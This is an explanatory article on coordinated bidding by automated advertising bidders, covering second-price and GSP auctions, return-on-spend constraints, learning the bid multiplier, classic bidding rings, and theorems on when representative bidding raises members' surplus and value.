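# Collusion among automated bidders in online advertising auctions

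## Ad auctions, automated bidders and the return-on-spend constraint

Collusion among automated bidders in online advertising is joint bidding by software that would otherwise compete for the same ad slots. Websites and search engines sell nearly all their ad space by auction, and advertisers increasingly leave the bidding to programs known as autobidders. The advertiser states a goal and some constraints, and the program picks a bid for every auction. A firm that runs several autobidders can choose their bids together to lower what its clients pay. Economists call this collusion without meaning that it breaks the law. Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020) note in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* that they use the word without making a legal assessment. Competition law has its own tests for when joint bidding is an illegal agreement.

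### How an ad slot finds a buyer

A search engine holds an auction each time a user types a query. It ranks the bids that advertisers have already placed on keywords and shows the winning ads with the search results. On other websites, the publisher's ad server manages the sale and display of ads, while an ad exchange conducts the auction in real time, as defined in the law firm Simpson Thacher's memo *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025). The auction ends before the page finishes loading, so a person has no time to consider the particular visitor and set a price.

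In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the seller's minimum (the reserve price), whichever is higher. A bidder's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. A bidder that cares about value minus payment can therefore do no better than bid exactly what the slot is worth to it, whatever the others do. Auction theorists call such a format truthful. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidding full value then leaves no gain, so each bidder tries to guess the lowest bid that would still win.

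Pricing search ads is complicated because a results page has several slots. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, by Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, gives an example with three advertisers, who value a click at $10, $4 and $2, and two slots. The upper slot brings 200 clicks an hour and the lower slot 100. The example shows why the first-price auctions that Overture, an early search advertising company, began using in 1997 were unstable. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a slot, the $10 advertiser bids $2.02 to take the top one, and the $4 advertiser responds with $2.03. Whatever the bids are, at least one advertiser wants to change its own.

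Google adopted the generalised second-price (GSP) auction in 2002. The highest bidder gets the top slot, the next bidder gets the slot below, and each winner pays, per click, the bid of the advertiser ranked just below it. Suppose three advertisers each bid what a click is worth to them, and the second-highest bid is $4 and the lowest is $2. If the top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100, the first advertiser pays $4 a click, or $800 an hour, and the second pays $2 a click, or $200 an hour.

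The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction ranks the bidders in the same order but charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because of its presence. The $10 advertiser pushes the $4 advertiser down a slot, where it loses 100 clicks worth $400, and pushes the $2 advertiser off the page, where it loses clicks worth $200, so the $10 advertiser pays $600. The $4 advertiser displaces only the $2 advertiser and pays $200, as under GSP.

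Under VCG, an advertiser can never gain by bidding anything other than its true value, but under GSP it sometimes can. Edelman and colleagues show this with an example in which the top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the lower slot gets 199. An advertiser that values a click at $10 and bids $10 wins the top slot, pays $4 a click and earns a surplus of $1,200 an hour. If it bids $3 instead, it gets the lower slot, pays $2 a click and earns a surplus of $1,592 an hour. With a single slot, GSP and VCG are both the ordinary second-price auction, so truthful bidding is optimal in both.

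All these formats have been used commercially. Decarolis and colleagues listed Google, Bing and Yahoo! as users of GSP for search ads, and Facebook as a user of VCG. First-price auctions have also returned. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by the Google researchers Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, reports that Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019 and that Twitter did the same for mobile apps in 2020. Most of the theory of coordinated autobidders nonetheless assumes a second-price auction for one slot, where the incentives are simplest.

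### Two kinds of bidder

An autobidder estimates the value of each ad slot by predicting how likely the visitor is to buy. If a sale is worth $50 to a shop and the software predicts that 2% of similar visitors will buy after seeing the ad, the slot is worth $1. How the software should use this value depends on the advertiser's goal.

Economic theory has usually assumed that a bidder is a utility maximiser, which maximises the difference between the value it wins and the money it pays. A value maximiser instead maximises the total value it wins within its constraints and gains nothing from unspent money. *The Landscape of Auto-Bidding Auctions* (Balseiro, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes value maximisation as becoming the prevailing objective in advertising markets. Aggarwal and colleagues give one practical reason, which is that utility maximisation requires advertisers to state the worth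 of a click or sale in money, and many find this difficult. It is easier to ask for as many sales as possible at an acceptable average cost.

Commercial autobidders use constraints of this kind. With a target cost per acquisition, the autobidder tries to get as many sales or sign-ups as it can while holding their average cost to a stated figure. A target return on ad spend also accounts for the value of each sale. Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* gives the example of a 500% target, meaning $5 of sales for each dollar of advertising, and explains that some sales will return more than the target and others less. Because the target applies to the average, the software can overpay for one slot if it has underpaid for another.

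The distinction matters for collusion because a utility maximiser that pays less keeps the difference, while a value maximiser values the saving only as a way to win more auctions.

### The return-on-spend problem

Number the auctions t = 1, 2, …, T. Let vₜ be the value of slot t to the advertiser, let xₜ equal 1 if the autobidder wins it and 0 if it loses, and let pₜ be the payment, which is zero after a loss. With a target of one dollar of value per dollar spent, the autobidder chooses its bids to

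maximise Σ vₜxₜ, subject to Σ (vₜxₜ − pₜ) ≥ 0.

The surplus from auction t is vₜxₜ − pₜ. The return-on-spend (RoS) constraint requires total surplus over all T auctions to be at least zero, but the bidder may take a loss on any single auction.

An advertiser with a different target τ has the constraint Σ vₜxₜ − τ Σ pₜ ≥ 0. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* that dividing every value by τ turns this into the form above. At Google's 500% target, τ is 5, so a slot with expected sales of $1 counts as 20 cents, and breaking even in these reduced values means earning exactly $5 of sales per dollar of spending. The objective is also divided by τ, which doesn't change the ranking of possible choices, so a target of 1 covers every case.

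### Why a value maximiser bids above value

Suppose an autobidder faces four second-price auctions with the following values and prices, where the price is the highest competing bid.

| Auction | Value | Price | Surplus if won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $4 | $6 |
| B | $6 | $5 | $1 |
| C | $8 | $12 | −$4 |
| D | $5 | $9 | −$4 |

A utility maximiser bids its values and wins A and B, for $16 of value and a surplus of $7. A value maximiser gains nothing from surplus itself, so it can use $4 of the $7 to cover the loss on C. Winning A, B and C gives it $24 of value for $21. Adding D would bring the total to $29 of value for $30, which breaks the constraint by $1.

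C and D would each use up $4 of surplus, but C is the better choice because it brings more value and its price is lower relative to that value (1.5 times against 1.8). In general, the autobidder should buy slots from the lowest ratio of price to value up, until the surplus from the cheap ones runs out. In a second-price auction, it can do this without knowing any prices in advance by bidding the same multiple of value on every slot. Here, bidding 1.6 times value wins A, B and C and loses D.

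The general factor comes from giving each dollar of surplus a weight λ, called the multiplier. Winning a slot at price p then contributes v + λ(v − p), which is positive when p is below (1 + 1/λ)v. A bid of (1 + 1/λ)v wins exactly those slots. The scarcer surplus is, the larger λ is and the closer the bid is to value. A factor of 1.6 corresponds to λ = 5/3.

Aggarwal and colleagues derive the same rule from a linear programme and prove that, with the correct weight, it yields the best possible selection of slots in any truthful auction. The proof does not apply to first-price auctions, where a higher bid also means a higher payment and the best bid is no longer a fixed multiple of value. Guan and colleagues note that bidding below value in a second-price auction would always satisfy the RoS constraint but could win less value than the constraint allows, so their model assumes that autobidders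 bid at least their value.

That assumption is safe for an advertiser with only an RoS constraint. Many advertisers also set a budget, which changes the factor multiplying their value to (1 + λ)/(μ + λ), where μ is the weight on the budget constraint. When μ exceeds 1, the autobidder bids less than its value, so results that depend on overbidding may not apply to advertisers with tight budgets.

### How the autobidder learns its multiplier

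The right λ depends on prices that the autobidder has not yet seen. Feng, Padmanabhan and Wang (2022), in *Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers*, give a short procedure for learning it. The autobidder starts at λ = 1, which means bidding twice its value, and fixes a step size α = 1/√T. In each round it observes the value of the slot, bids (1 + 1/λ)v, sees whether it won and what it paid, and then updates the multiplier:

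λ ← λ · exp(−α · surplus).

A profitable win lowers λ and raises the next bid relative to value. A win at a loss does the reverse, and a lost auction changes nothing.

In an example with T = 100, α is 0.1, and values and prices range from 0 to 1. In the first round the slot is worth 0.6 and the autobidder bids 1.2. The highest competing bid is 0.2, so the autobidder wins with a surplus of 0.4, and λ falls to exp(−0.04), about 0.961. In the second round the slot is worth 0.5 and the factor 1 + 1/λ is 2.04, so the autobidder bids 1.02. The highest competing bid is 0.8, and the autobidder wins again, with a surplus of −0.3. A bidder who offered its true value would have lost. λ rises to 0.961 × exp(0.03), about 0.990, so the next bid will be 2.01 times the slot's value.

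Because the exponents add up, the multiplier λ at any moment equals exp(−α × total surplus so far). With an accumulated surplus of 10, the autobidder in this example would bid about 3.7 times value, and with a deficit of 10, about 1.4 times value. Its bid never falls below value, however large the deficit, and it recovers only by winning at prices below value.

This type of procedure is called mirror descent. It adjusts a quantity step by step in response to gains and losses, on a scale the designer chooses. Feng and colleagues chose a scale on which λ changes by a proportion of its current value. They found that the more familiar alternative, which changes λ by fixed amounts, penalizes overspending too mildly to give a good guarantee. Guan and colleagues prove their results on total value for a wider family of mirror-descent rules that includes the proportional one.

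Feng and colleagues measure the algorithm's performance by its regret and its constraint violation. Regret is the expected gap between the total value the autobidder wins and the total it could have won had it known every auction in advance. The algorithm's regret is O(√T), which means it grows no faster than a constant times the square root of the number of auctions, T, so the regret per auction shrinks towards zero. The violation is the amount by which total payment exceeds total value, and it is at most 2√T log T.

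The violation bound holds because the update rule has pushed λ above T by the time the deficit passes √T log T. The autobidder then bids at most v/T more than its value, so each later win can lose at most 1/T, and the remaining rounds together add very little to the deficit. The bound is much more useful for large campaigns than for small ones. Over a million auctions it is about 27,600, or under 3 cents per auction if the most valuable slot is worth a dollar. For the 100 auctions of the worked example it is 92, close to the maximum possible loss of 100.

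An advertiser that cannot accept any violation of the constraint can use a stricter version of the algorithm. The autobidder first bids exactly its value, which never loses money in a truthful auction, until it has built a surplus of 2√T log T. It then starts the algorithm, and the surplus covers any later deficit. Feng and colleagues prove that this version never violates the constraint and has regret O(√T log T), provided truthful bidding earns some fixed positive surplus per auction on average.

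Both regret bounds also assume that values and prices come from the same unknown distribution in every round, independently of earlier rounds. This is a fair approximation for one autobidder in a large and steady market, but not for several autobidders that learn while bidding against each other, because the price each one faces then depends on the others' changing multipliers. The violation bound needs weaker assumptions, since its proof works for any sequence of auctions in which prices stay within the fixed range.

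### Who controls several bidders

Guan and colleagues distinguish two situations in which one party can set several bids at once. In the first, several advertisers, each with its own ad, hand their bidding to a common agent, which coordinates their autobidders. In the second, a single advertiser owns many ads that qualify for the same slot; they name Amazon, Temu and Shein as companies that might run many campaigns at once. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but one retailer's campaigns share an owner, while an agent's clients may be rivals.

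According to Decarolis and colleagues, advertisers have been delegating their campaigns to specialised marketing agencies since at least 2011. Many of these agencies belong to a few networks, seven in the United States, that bid through central trading desks. In 2016 the seven had a combined revenue one third that of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Because bidding is centralised in this way, the same firm increasingly bids for different advertisers in one auction. Decarolis and colleagues argue that the best bids for its clients resemble those of a cartel, even if no client has asked for collusion.

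Software makes joint control even easier. Google's help page *About Search Ads 360 Target ROAS bidding* describes a single strategy that sets bids for several search campaigns so that their average return meets a common target. One system then controls all their bids, but the shared target is not evidence that the campaigns avoid bidding against each other. Aggarwal and colleagues observe that autobidders may also belong to the advertising platform. In that case, the company that sells the ad slots also sets the bids for many of the buyers.

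A coalition is a set of bidders whose bids one party decides jointly. The outside bid is the highest bid from anyone else, or the reserve price if that is higher. The natural comparison is independent bidding, in which each member runs its own learning algorithm and treats the other members as competitors. A member that wins then pays the larger of the outside bid and the highest bid from a fellow member. A coalition cannot change the outside bid, but it can lower the highest bid from a fellow member to zero by keeping its other members out of the auction.

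## How bidding through one representative lowers the price

### The bidding ring

Bidders at salerooms agreed not to compete with each other long before software placed bids. In *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, Graham and Marshall (1987) modelled such a group, known in the trade as a ring, after interviewing ring members and auctioneers who fought them. A ring appoints one member to bid for everybody, and no two members seriously bid against each other. Rings were common, and one retired auctioneer said that in 40 years he had never attended an auction without one.

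Suppose a ring has two members, who value an item at $10 and $8, and the highest bid from anyone else is $5. In a second-price auction, if the members don't collude, they both bid their values, and the $10 member wins and pays $8. If the $8 member bids zero instead, the $10 member still wins but pays $5. The ring saves $3 at the seller's expense.

The saving depends on the outside bid. If that bid is $9, the $10 member pays $9 whether or not its partner bids, so the ring saves nothing by holding the partner back. If it is $12, the ring loses the auction either way. A ring gains only when its members have the two highest values in the auction, and its gain is the second-highest value in the ring minus the outside bid.

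The ring also needs the member who values the item most to bid. If the $8 member bid for the ring and kept the item, the surplus would be $3 instead of $5, and at an outside bid of $9 the ring would miss an item worth buying. But members know only their own values, and each might exaggerate to be chosen. Graham and Marshall solve this with a private auction before the real one. Each member reports a value to a ring centre, an outsider who acts as the ring's banker. The centre tells the member with the highest report to bid that amount and tells the others to bid zero.

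In the example, the $10 member pays the seller $5 and then pays the centre $3, the difference between the second-highest report and the price. Its total cost is $8, the same as it would have paid without a ring. The centre pays every member a fixed sum in advance, equal to the ring's expected saving divided by the number of members. A member's report therefore affects whether it gets the item but not how much it pays, and honest reporting is its best policy for the same reason that truthful bidding is best in a second-price auction.

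### From one sale to thousands of ad auctions

Guan and colleagues apply the same idea to autobidders in a paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Unlike in the saleroom, the auctions repeat, so each bidder's software learns from earlier results, and the bidders are value maximisers, so they bid above their values. Both differences affect the price.

Overbidding makes competition inside the coalition more expensive. If the two members in the example each bid 1.5 times their value, their bids are $15 and $12. The member whose value is $10 wins and pays $12, a loss of $2. If its partner stays silent, it pays the outside bid of $5 and earns a surplus of $5. The partner's silence therefore saves $7, compared with $3 when both members bid truthfully.

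Overbidding can also cost the coalition money even when the other members don't bid. If the outside bid is $13, the member that values the slot at $10 wins with its bid of $15, pays $13 and loses $3. A truthful bidder would have let the slot go. Coordination could make such losses more frequent, because autobidders that have accumulated surplus bid higher. Coordination therefore may not increase the members' total surplus, and the model is designed to determine whether it does.

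The coalition's N members take part in T second-price auctions, each for a single slot. In every auction, each member draws a value between 0 and some maximum B from the same continuous distribution F. The draws are independent across members and auctions. Guan and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that platforms usually select similar ads to compete for a slot. The outside bid is a fresh draw from another distribution D, also between 0 and B. In this model, outsiders never learn that the coalition exists or adapt to it.

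Every member uses the same bidding algorithm. The algorithm may use the member's own past values, bids and results in any way, as long as it never bids below the member's current value. Under independent bidding, all N algorithms submit their bids. Under representative bidding, the coordinator submits the algorithm's bid for the member with the highest value and enters zero for the rest.

The representative changes from auction to auction. All members' values come from the same distribution, so each member has a 1/N chance of being the representative in any auction, and over a long campaign members serve about equally often. The model therefore doesn't need the ring centre's payments. If members' values came from different distributions, some members would serve more often than others.

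A coordinator following this rule has to know every member's value. An agency whose software predicts the value of each slot for each client already has this information. Guan and colleagues suggest that a coordinator without it might send in the member with the highest bid, but that member may not have the highest value. For example, a member that values the slot at $8 and bids twice its value would offer $16, and would be chosen over a member that values the slot at $10 and bids 1.5 times its value, or $15.

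The comparison with independent bidding suits an agency's clients well, because each of them could run its own software and compete with the rest. It suits a single retailer with many campaigns less well. Google's answers to advertisers, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Allow Same Advertiser To Show Ads In Top Ads*, state that an advertiser never bids against itself in the auction for the top ads or in the one for the bottom ads. On Google's search pages, then, a retailer's second campaign doesn't raise the price it pays, even if the retailer does nothing to coordinate the two.

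### When coordination is sure to raise surplus

For a given auction, let h be the highest value in the coalition, s the second-highest, and d the outside bid. Write (x)₊ for x when x is positive and for zero otherwise. Guan and colleagues define

Δ = E[(s − d)₊ − (d − h)₊],

where E denotes the average over all possible draws of the values and the outside bid.

The term (s − d)₊ is the saving from Graham and Marshall's ring, which is how much the price falls when the second-highest member stops bidding, if the members would otherwise have bid truthfully. The term (d − h)₊ is the most the representative can lose by overbidding. When the outside bid d exceeds h, the highest value in the coalition, a representative that wins anyway loses d − h.

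With member values of $10 and $8, an outside bid of $5 adds $3 to the average, a bid of $9 adds nothing, and a bid of $13 subtracts $3. The saving requires an outside bid below the second-highest member value and the loss requires one above the highest, so the two never occur in the same auction.

Both terms are unfavourable to coordination. The saving leaves out the extra cost of a bidding war between members who overbid, and the loss assumes that the representative wins every auction, however high the price. If Δ is still zero or positive, coordination should pay under almost any circumstances, and Theorem 3.1 of the paper makes this precise. If Δ ≥ 0, then for every algorithm that never bids below value, and for every member,

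expected surplus under representative bidding − expected surplus under independent bidding ≥ TΔ/N.

If Δ < 0, at least one such algorithm gives every member a lower expected surplus under representative bidding once T is large enough.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof of the guarantee compares both arrangements with a third, in which all N members bid exactly their values. Truthful bidding gives each member at least as much surplus as independent overbidding, and representative bidding gives each member at least TΔ/N more than truthful bidding.

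Guan and colleagues justify the comparison between truthful bidding and independent overbidding in one line, citing the fact that truthful bidding is optimal in a second-price auction. That fact covers a change in one member's bid while the other bids stay the same, but here the other members change their bids too, so the argument needs two steps. First, if one member lowers its bid to its value while all other bids stay the same, its surplus cannot fall, because it stops winning only auctions where the price was above its value. Second, if the other members then lower their bids to their values, the highest competing bid cannot rise, and a truthful bidder never loses from facing a lower competing bid.

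The example with bids of $15 and $12 shows both moves. The $10 member begins with a loss of $2. When it lowers its bid to $10, it loses the auction to the $12 bid and its surplus rises to zero. When its partner then lowers its bid from $12 to $8, the $10 member wins at $8 and earns $2. The argument applies to each auction separately and does not depend on how the algorithms chose their bids, so it also covers members with different multipliers.

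Truthful and representative bidding are harder to compare because the representative still overbids. A member without the highest value wins nothing either way, so its surplus is zero in both cases. The member with the highest value, h, has an algorithm that submits a bid b of at least h. How this member's surplus compares in the two cases depends on where the outside bid falls relative to h and b.

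| Outside bid d | All members bid truthfully | Representative bids b | Change in surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below h | Wins and pays the larger of s and d | Wins and pays d | +(s − d)₊ |
| Between h and b | Loses | Wins and pays d | −(d − h) |
| Above b | Loses | Loses | 0 |

The change in surplus depends on b only through the boundary between the last two rows. A higher bid makes the representative buy at a loss in some auctions where it would otherwise have bought nothing. In the worst case, b is so high that the representative wins every auction, and it loses d − h whenever the outside bid d exceeds h. Whatever the algorithm does, the change in surplus is therefore at least (s − d)₊ − (d − h)₊, and the average of this lower bound is Δ.

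Each member is the representative with probability 1/N, so its expected gain in one auction is at least Δ/N. This bound holds whatever happened in earlier auctions, because the values and the outside bid are drawn anew each time and don't depend on past bids. Over T auctions, the expected gain is therefore at least TΔ/N, and it is at least as large when compared with independent overbidding.

The guarantee holds on average, so a member may gain less by chance in a short campaign. Guan and colleagues prove that each member gains at least half the guaranteed amount, TΔ/(2N), with probability at least 1 − exp(−TΔ²/(32B²N²)). For four members with Δ = 1/6 and values between 0 and 1, this lower bound is above 99% over 100,000 auctions but only about 20% over 4,000. The true probability may be much higher, but the proof does not establish that.

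### Calculating Δ

Suppose that member values and the outside bid are all uniform between 0 and 1, so that every number in the range is equally likely. For a given s, averaging (s − d)₊ over d gives

∫₀ˢ (s − d) dd = s²/2.

Similarly, averaging (d − h)₊ over d for a given h gives (1 − h)²/2. The remaining step is to average these two expressions over the members' values.

The second-highest of N uniform values has density N(N − 1)s^(N−2)(1 − s). One member has the value s, one of the others is above it, and the remaining N − 2 are below it. Hence

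E[s²] = N(N − 1) ∫₀¹ (s^N − s^(N+1)) ds = N(N − 1)/((N + 1)(N + 2)).

The highest value has density N·h^(N−1), and a similar integral gives E[(1 − h)²] = 2/((N + 1)(N + 2)). Halving both and subtracting,

Δ = (N(N − 1) − 2)/(2(N + 1)(N + 2)) = (N − 2)/(2(N + 2)).

| Members N | Expected saving | Expected worst loss | Δ | Guaranteed gain per member per auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
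| 3 | 3/20 | 1/20 | 1/10 | 1/30 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1/30 | 1/6 | 1/24 |

With two members, the saving and the worst loss cancel, so the theorem guarantees only that coordination does no harm on average. A third member raises the second-highest value, which increases the saving, and the highest value, which leaves fewer outside bids above it. Four members bidding in 10,000 auctions would each gain at least 417 on average, in units where the most valuable slot is worth 1.

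Stronger outside competition can make Δ negative. If the outside bid follows the Beta(3,2) distribution, a hump-shaped curve between 0 and 1 with density 12d²(1 − d), its average is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the uniform distribution. The same method then gives an average saving of s⁴ − (3/5)s⁵ for a given s, and an average worst loss of 3/5 − h + h⁴ − (3/5)h⁵ for a given h.

For two members with uniform values, the expected saving is 4/105 and the expected worst loss is 10/105, so Δ = −6/105 = −2/35. The outside bid is often above both members' values and is seldom low enough for withholding a bid to save much. With a third member, the expected saving rises to 22/280 and the expected worst loss falls to 15/280, so Δ = 7/280 = 1/40.

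Guan and colleagues prove that, in their model, Δ is always non-negative once the coalition has enough members. As the coalition grows, its two highest values both approach the maximum B, and Δ approaches B minus the average outside bid. The model caps outside bids at B, so this limit cannot be negative. Real outsiders may use autobidders and sometimes bid more than B, but the limit stays positive as long as their average bid is below B. Such outsiders would also adjust their multipliers in response to the coalition, a harder problem that Guan and colleagues leave for later work.

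### An algorithm that coordination hurts

If the autobidders used the same fixed multiplier with and without coordination, the sign of Δ would not matter. The coalition's highest bid would not change, so the same member would win the same slots, and it would pay the outside bid where it might otherwise have paid a partner's higher bid. Coordination can reduce surplus only if it changes how the algorithm bids.

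To prove the negative half of the theorem, Guan and colleagues construct an algorithm that changes its behaviour drastically. It bids the member's value until the member has once bid zero. From the next auction on, it bids the maximum of 1 whenever the coordinator selects that member. (Values again run from 0 to 1.)

Under independent bidding, no member ever bids zero, so all of them bid truthfully throughout. Under representative bidding, each member bids zero the first time a partner has a higher value, and from then on it wins every auction in which it is the representative, at any price. This is the worst case in the proof of the guarantee, and it happens in nearly every auction. Each member's expected change in surplus is

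TΔ/N + L(1 − N^(−T))/(N − 1),

where L is the expected worst loss, E[(d − h)₊]. The second part reflects the few auctions before a member's first silence, when it still bids truthfully and enjoys lower prices at no risk. It never exceeds L/(N − 1), so a negative Δ wins out as T grows. With two members and the Beta(3,2) outside bid, the total change is already negative after three auctions, and after 1,000 it is about −28.5 for each member.

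Coordination reduces the pair's surplus, but a value maximiser needs surplus only to satisfy its constraint. In this example, the truthful pair wins slots worth 10/21 (about 0.48) per auction and has a surplus of 13/105 (about 0.12). Once both members of the coordinated pair are bidding 1, they win every slot, at an average value of 2/3 and an average price of 3/5, for a surplus of 1/15 (about 0.07). The coordinated pair still satisfies the RoS constraint and wins 40% more value. An advertiser that wanted as much value as possible at break-even would therefore prefer the coordinated outcome, even though it is worse by the theorem's measure.

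Autobidders in use also respond differently to silence. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, companies can use past data to estimate the multiplier applied to value and update it through control loops. Under mirror descent, a silent auction leaves the multiplier unchanged, as any lost auction does. Neither design would jump to the maximum bid because of a single zero.

When an advertiser has a budget, the algorithm bids slightly more relative to value after a member sits out an auction. In the version that Feng and colleagues wrote for advertisers with both constraints, the weight μ on the budget falls after any auction in which the advertiser spends less than its average allowance, and a lower μ means a higher bid. With 10,000 auctions and an average allowance of 0.1 per auction, sitting out one auction, and so spending nothing, lowers μ by only about 0.001. Because μ cannot go below zero,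 the bid never exceeds the usual (1 + 1/λ) times value.

Real algorithms can still reach very high bids under coordination, but more slowly, as cheap wins add to their surplus. Guan and colleagues prove that when Δ is positive, the multipliers of coordinated mirror-descent bidders tend to zero as the campaign gets longer, so their bids rise without limit. The same happens with the two members facing Beta(3,2) bids, even though Δ is negative, because the coalition can win every slot and still keep a surplus. So the coordinated side of the counterexample is fairly realistic in the long run.

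In the independent case, value maximisers bid truthfully and leave a surplus of 0.12 per auction unspent. Independent mirror-descent bidders would instead keep raising their bids while surplus accumulated, until the prices they imposed on each other had used it up. Their average surplus would end near zero, below the 0.07 that the coordinated pair keeps. Coordination would therefore raise surplus for these algorithms even in the market used as the failing case.

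No simulation has tested that case, since Guan and colleagues chose only distributions with Δ ≥ 0 for their synthetic tests. But their results show how far the guarantee understates the gain when members use Feng and colleagues' algorithm. With three members and Beta(3,2) outside bids, the coalition's total surplus per auction averaged −0.049 under independent bidding and 0.153 under representative bidding, over 100 simulations of 4,000 auctions. The gain of 0.202 is about eight times the guaranteed 0.025. Truthful bidding would have given the three members 0.125, so most of the improvement came from ending the bidding war among them, which Δ does not include.

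## How the savings are spent on winning more auctions

Bidders who form a ring in a saleroom keep what they save as money. *Bidder collusion*, an economics paper on rings in first-price and second-price auctions, describes how, in a second-price auction, the ring member who values an item most bids as it would without the ring. Such a ring wins the same items as before but pays less for them.

Value maximisers spend the savings on winning more auctions. When a member's partners stop bidding against it, its surplus grows, its software raises its bids, and it wins slots it could not afford before. Outside bidders lose slots as a result.

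### An example with two slots

Suppose members A and B are interested in two slots. A values each slot at $10 and B values each at $8. The outside bid is $4 for the first slot and $13 for the second. Both members must satisfy their RoS constraints exactly, and neither bids below its value.

Under independent bidding, B bids at least $8 for the first slot, so A pays at least $8 and has a surplus of at most $2. That surplus cannot cover the loss of at least $3 that A would take on the second slot, which would cost it at least $13. B cannot afford either slot, since it would have to pay at least $10 to outbid A for the first and at least $13 for the second. The outside bidder therefore wins the second slot and pays at least $10, because A bids at least its value. The seller collects at least $18 in all.

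If B bids zero, A pays $4 for the first slot and has a surplus of $6. By bidding a little over 1.3 times its value, A also wins the second slot for $13 and loses $3 on it. A now has $20 of value for $17, so it still meets its constraint with $3 to spare.

The table adds a third case for comparison, in which A and B are utility maximisers in a classic ring and A bids exactly its value.

| | Independent bidding | Classic ring | Coordinated value maximisers |
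|---|---|---|---|
| Slots won by A | First | First | Both |
| Coalition's value | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Coalition's surplus | At most $2 | $6 | $3 |
| Seller's revenue | At least $18 | $14 | $17 |
| Total value, if $13 is the outsider's true value | $23 | $23 | $20 |

The classic ring costs the seller at least $4 but doesn't change who wins the slots. The value maximisers cost the seller less because they spend part of their saving in the second auction. But they win a slot that an outsider values more, which lowers the total value of the two slots to their winners from $23 to $20.

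Coordination changes who wins the second slot only when the outside bid is between $12 and $16. If B competes and bids exactly $8, A has $2 to spare and can pay up to $12 for the second slot. If B stays out, A has $6 to spare and can pay up to $16. A would therefore buy both slots against an outside bid of $11 and lose the second slot to an outside bid of $17, whether or not B competed.

An advertiser's account might show a modest fall in return and a large rise in sales. At Google's example target of 500%, a slot worth $10 after scaling brings $50 of sales. Under independent bidding, A gets $50 of sales for at least $8, a return of at most 625%. Under coordination, it gets $100 of sales for $17, a return of 588%, which is still above the target.

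### Reducing the coalition to a single bidder

Guan and colleagues extend this reasoning to long campaigns in which values and outside bids vary at random. Their Theorem 4.1 applies to members that all use the same mirror-descent algorithm, such as the one by Feng and colleagues. It compares the coalition's average value per auction under the two arrangements and proves that, as the number of auctions T grows,

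lim inf E[value under representative bidding − value under independent bidding] ≥ 0.

In the long run, the coalition gets at least as much value by coordinating as it would if its members competed. This theorem does not depend on Δ, the average saving from withheld bids minus the worst loss from overbidding. Δ determines whether coordination is guaranteed to raise surplus.

The proof begins by replacing the coalition with one bidder. Let h again be the highest value in the coalition and d the outside bid. A representative with multiplier λ bids (1 + 1/λ)h and wins if this exceeds d. Its average surplus is

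G(λ) = E[(h − d) · 1{(1 + 1/λ)h > d}],

where the last factor is 1 after a win and 0 after a loss. The other members bid zero, so their multipliers have no effect on this surplus. Each member has a 1/N chance of being the representative, and its expected surplus per auction is therefore G(λ)/N, where λ is its own multiplier. The N members face N separate copies of the same problem, each with a single bidder whose value is h and whose only competitor is the outside bid.

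G increases with λ, because a larger λ lowers the representative's bid towards its value, and the representative gives up only auctions that it would have won at a loss. As λ grows very large, the representative bids almost exactly its value and G is positive. As λ approaches zero, the representative wins every auction and G approaches E[h] − E[d]. Guan and colleagues define the reference multiplier λ⋆ as the lowest λ at which G is not negative. This λ gives the most aggressive bidding that the RoS constraint allows on average.

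### Why the members' bids settle at λ⋆

When a member's multiplier λ is above λ⋆, the member earns a positive surplus on average and its algorithm lowers λ. If λ falls below a positive λ⋆, the member loses money on average and its algorithm raises λ. Individual auctions still push λ up or down at random, so the proof has to show that this randomness does not keep λ away from λ⋆.

The proof tracks the squared distance between log λ and its target, log λ⋆. One auction changes log λ by at most B/√T, where B is the highest possible value, so randomness adds at most B²/T to the expected squared distance in each auction and at most B² over the whole campaign. Whenever log λ is more than some fixed distance from its target, the average pull back towards the target reduces the squared distance by an amount proportional to 1/√T. Since the squared distance cannot become negative, log λ can be that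 far away in only about √T of the T auctions, a share that shrinks as the campaign gets longer.

If λ⋆ is zero, log λ has no finite target and falls without limit. A similar argument shows that λ exceeds any fixed positive level in only about √T auctions. Whether λ⋆ is positive or zero, the coalition's average value approaches V(λ⋆), where V(λ) is the average value the single bidder wins with multiplier λ. When λ⋆ is zero, the bidder eventually wins everything, so V(λ⋆) is E[h].

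### Why independent members cannot do better

Independent members are harder to analyse because each one's bid affects the price that the others pay. In *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024) prove that two autobidders always settle into an equilibrium in a model where items and values stay fixed and bids adjust continuously. They also found a market with three autobidders in which the bids cycle indefinitely. A proof that first worked out where independent bidders end up would have to deal with such cycles.

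Guan and colleagues avoid this by finding an upper limit on the value of independent bidding that holds whatever path the bids take. They imagine a virtual bidder that has value h in every auction, submits the highest of the members' independent bids, and competes only with the outside bid. In the two-slot example, the virtual bidder would value the first slot at $10 and pay $4 for it, while the real A pays at least $8.

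The virtual bidder wins whenever a member wins. Its value is at least as high as the real winner's, and sometimes higher, because the member with the highest bid doesn't always have the highest value. It also never pays more, because the other members' bids don't count toward its price. Its total value and total surplus are therefore at least as large as the coalition's.

The members' own algorithms keep the coalition's deficit small. Feng and colleagues' limit on the deficit assumes that prices stay within a fixed range, but an overbidding partner can push the price above B. Guan and colleagues therefore cap the loss they count in each auction at B, the most the virtual bidder can lose. With this cap, each member's total deficit grows more slowly than T, so the virtual bidder at least nearly breaks even on average per auction.

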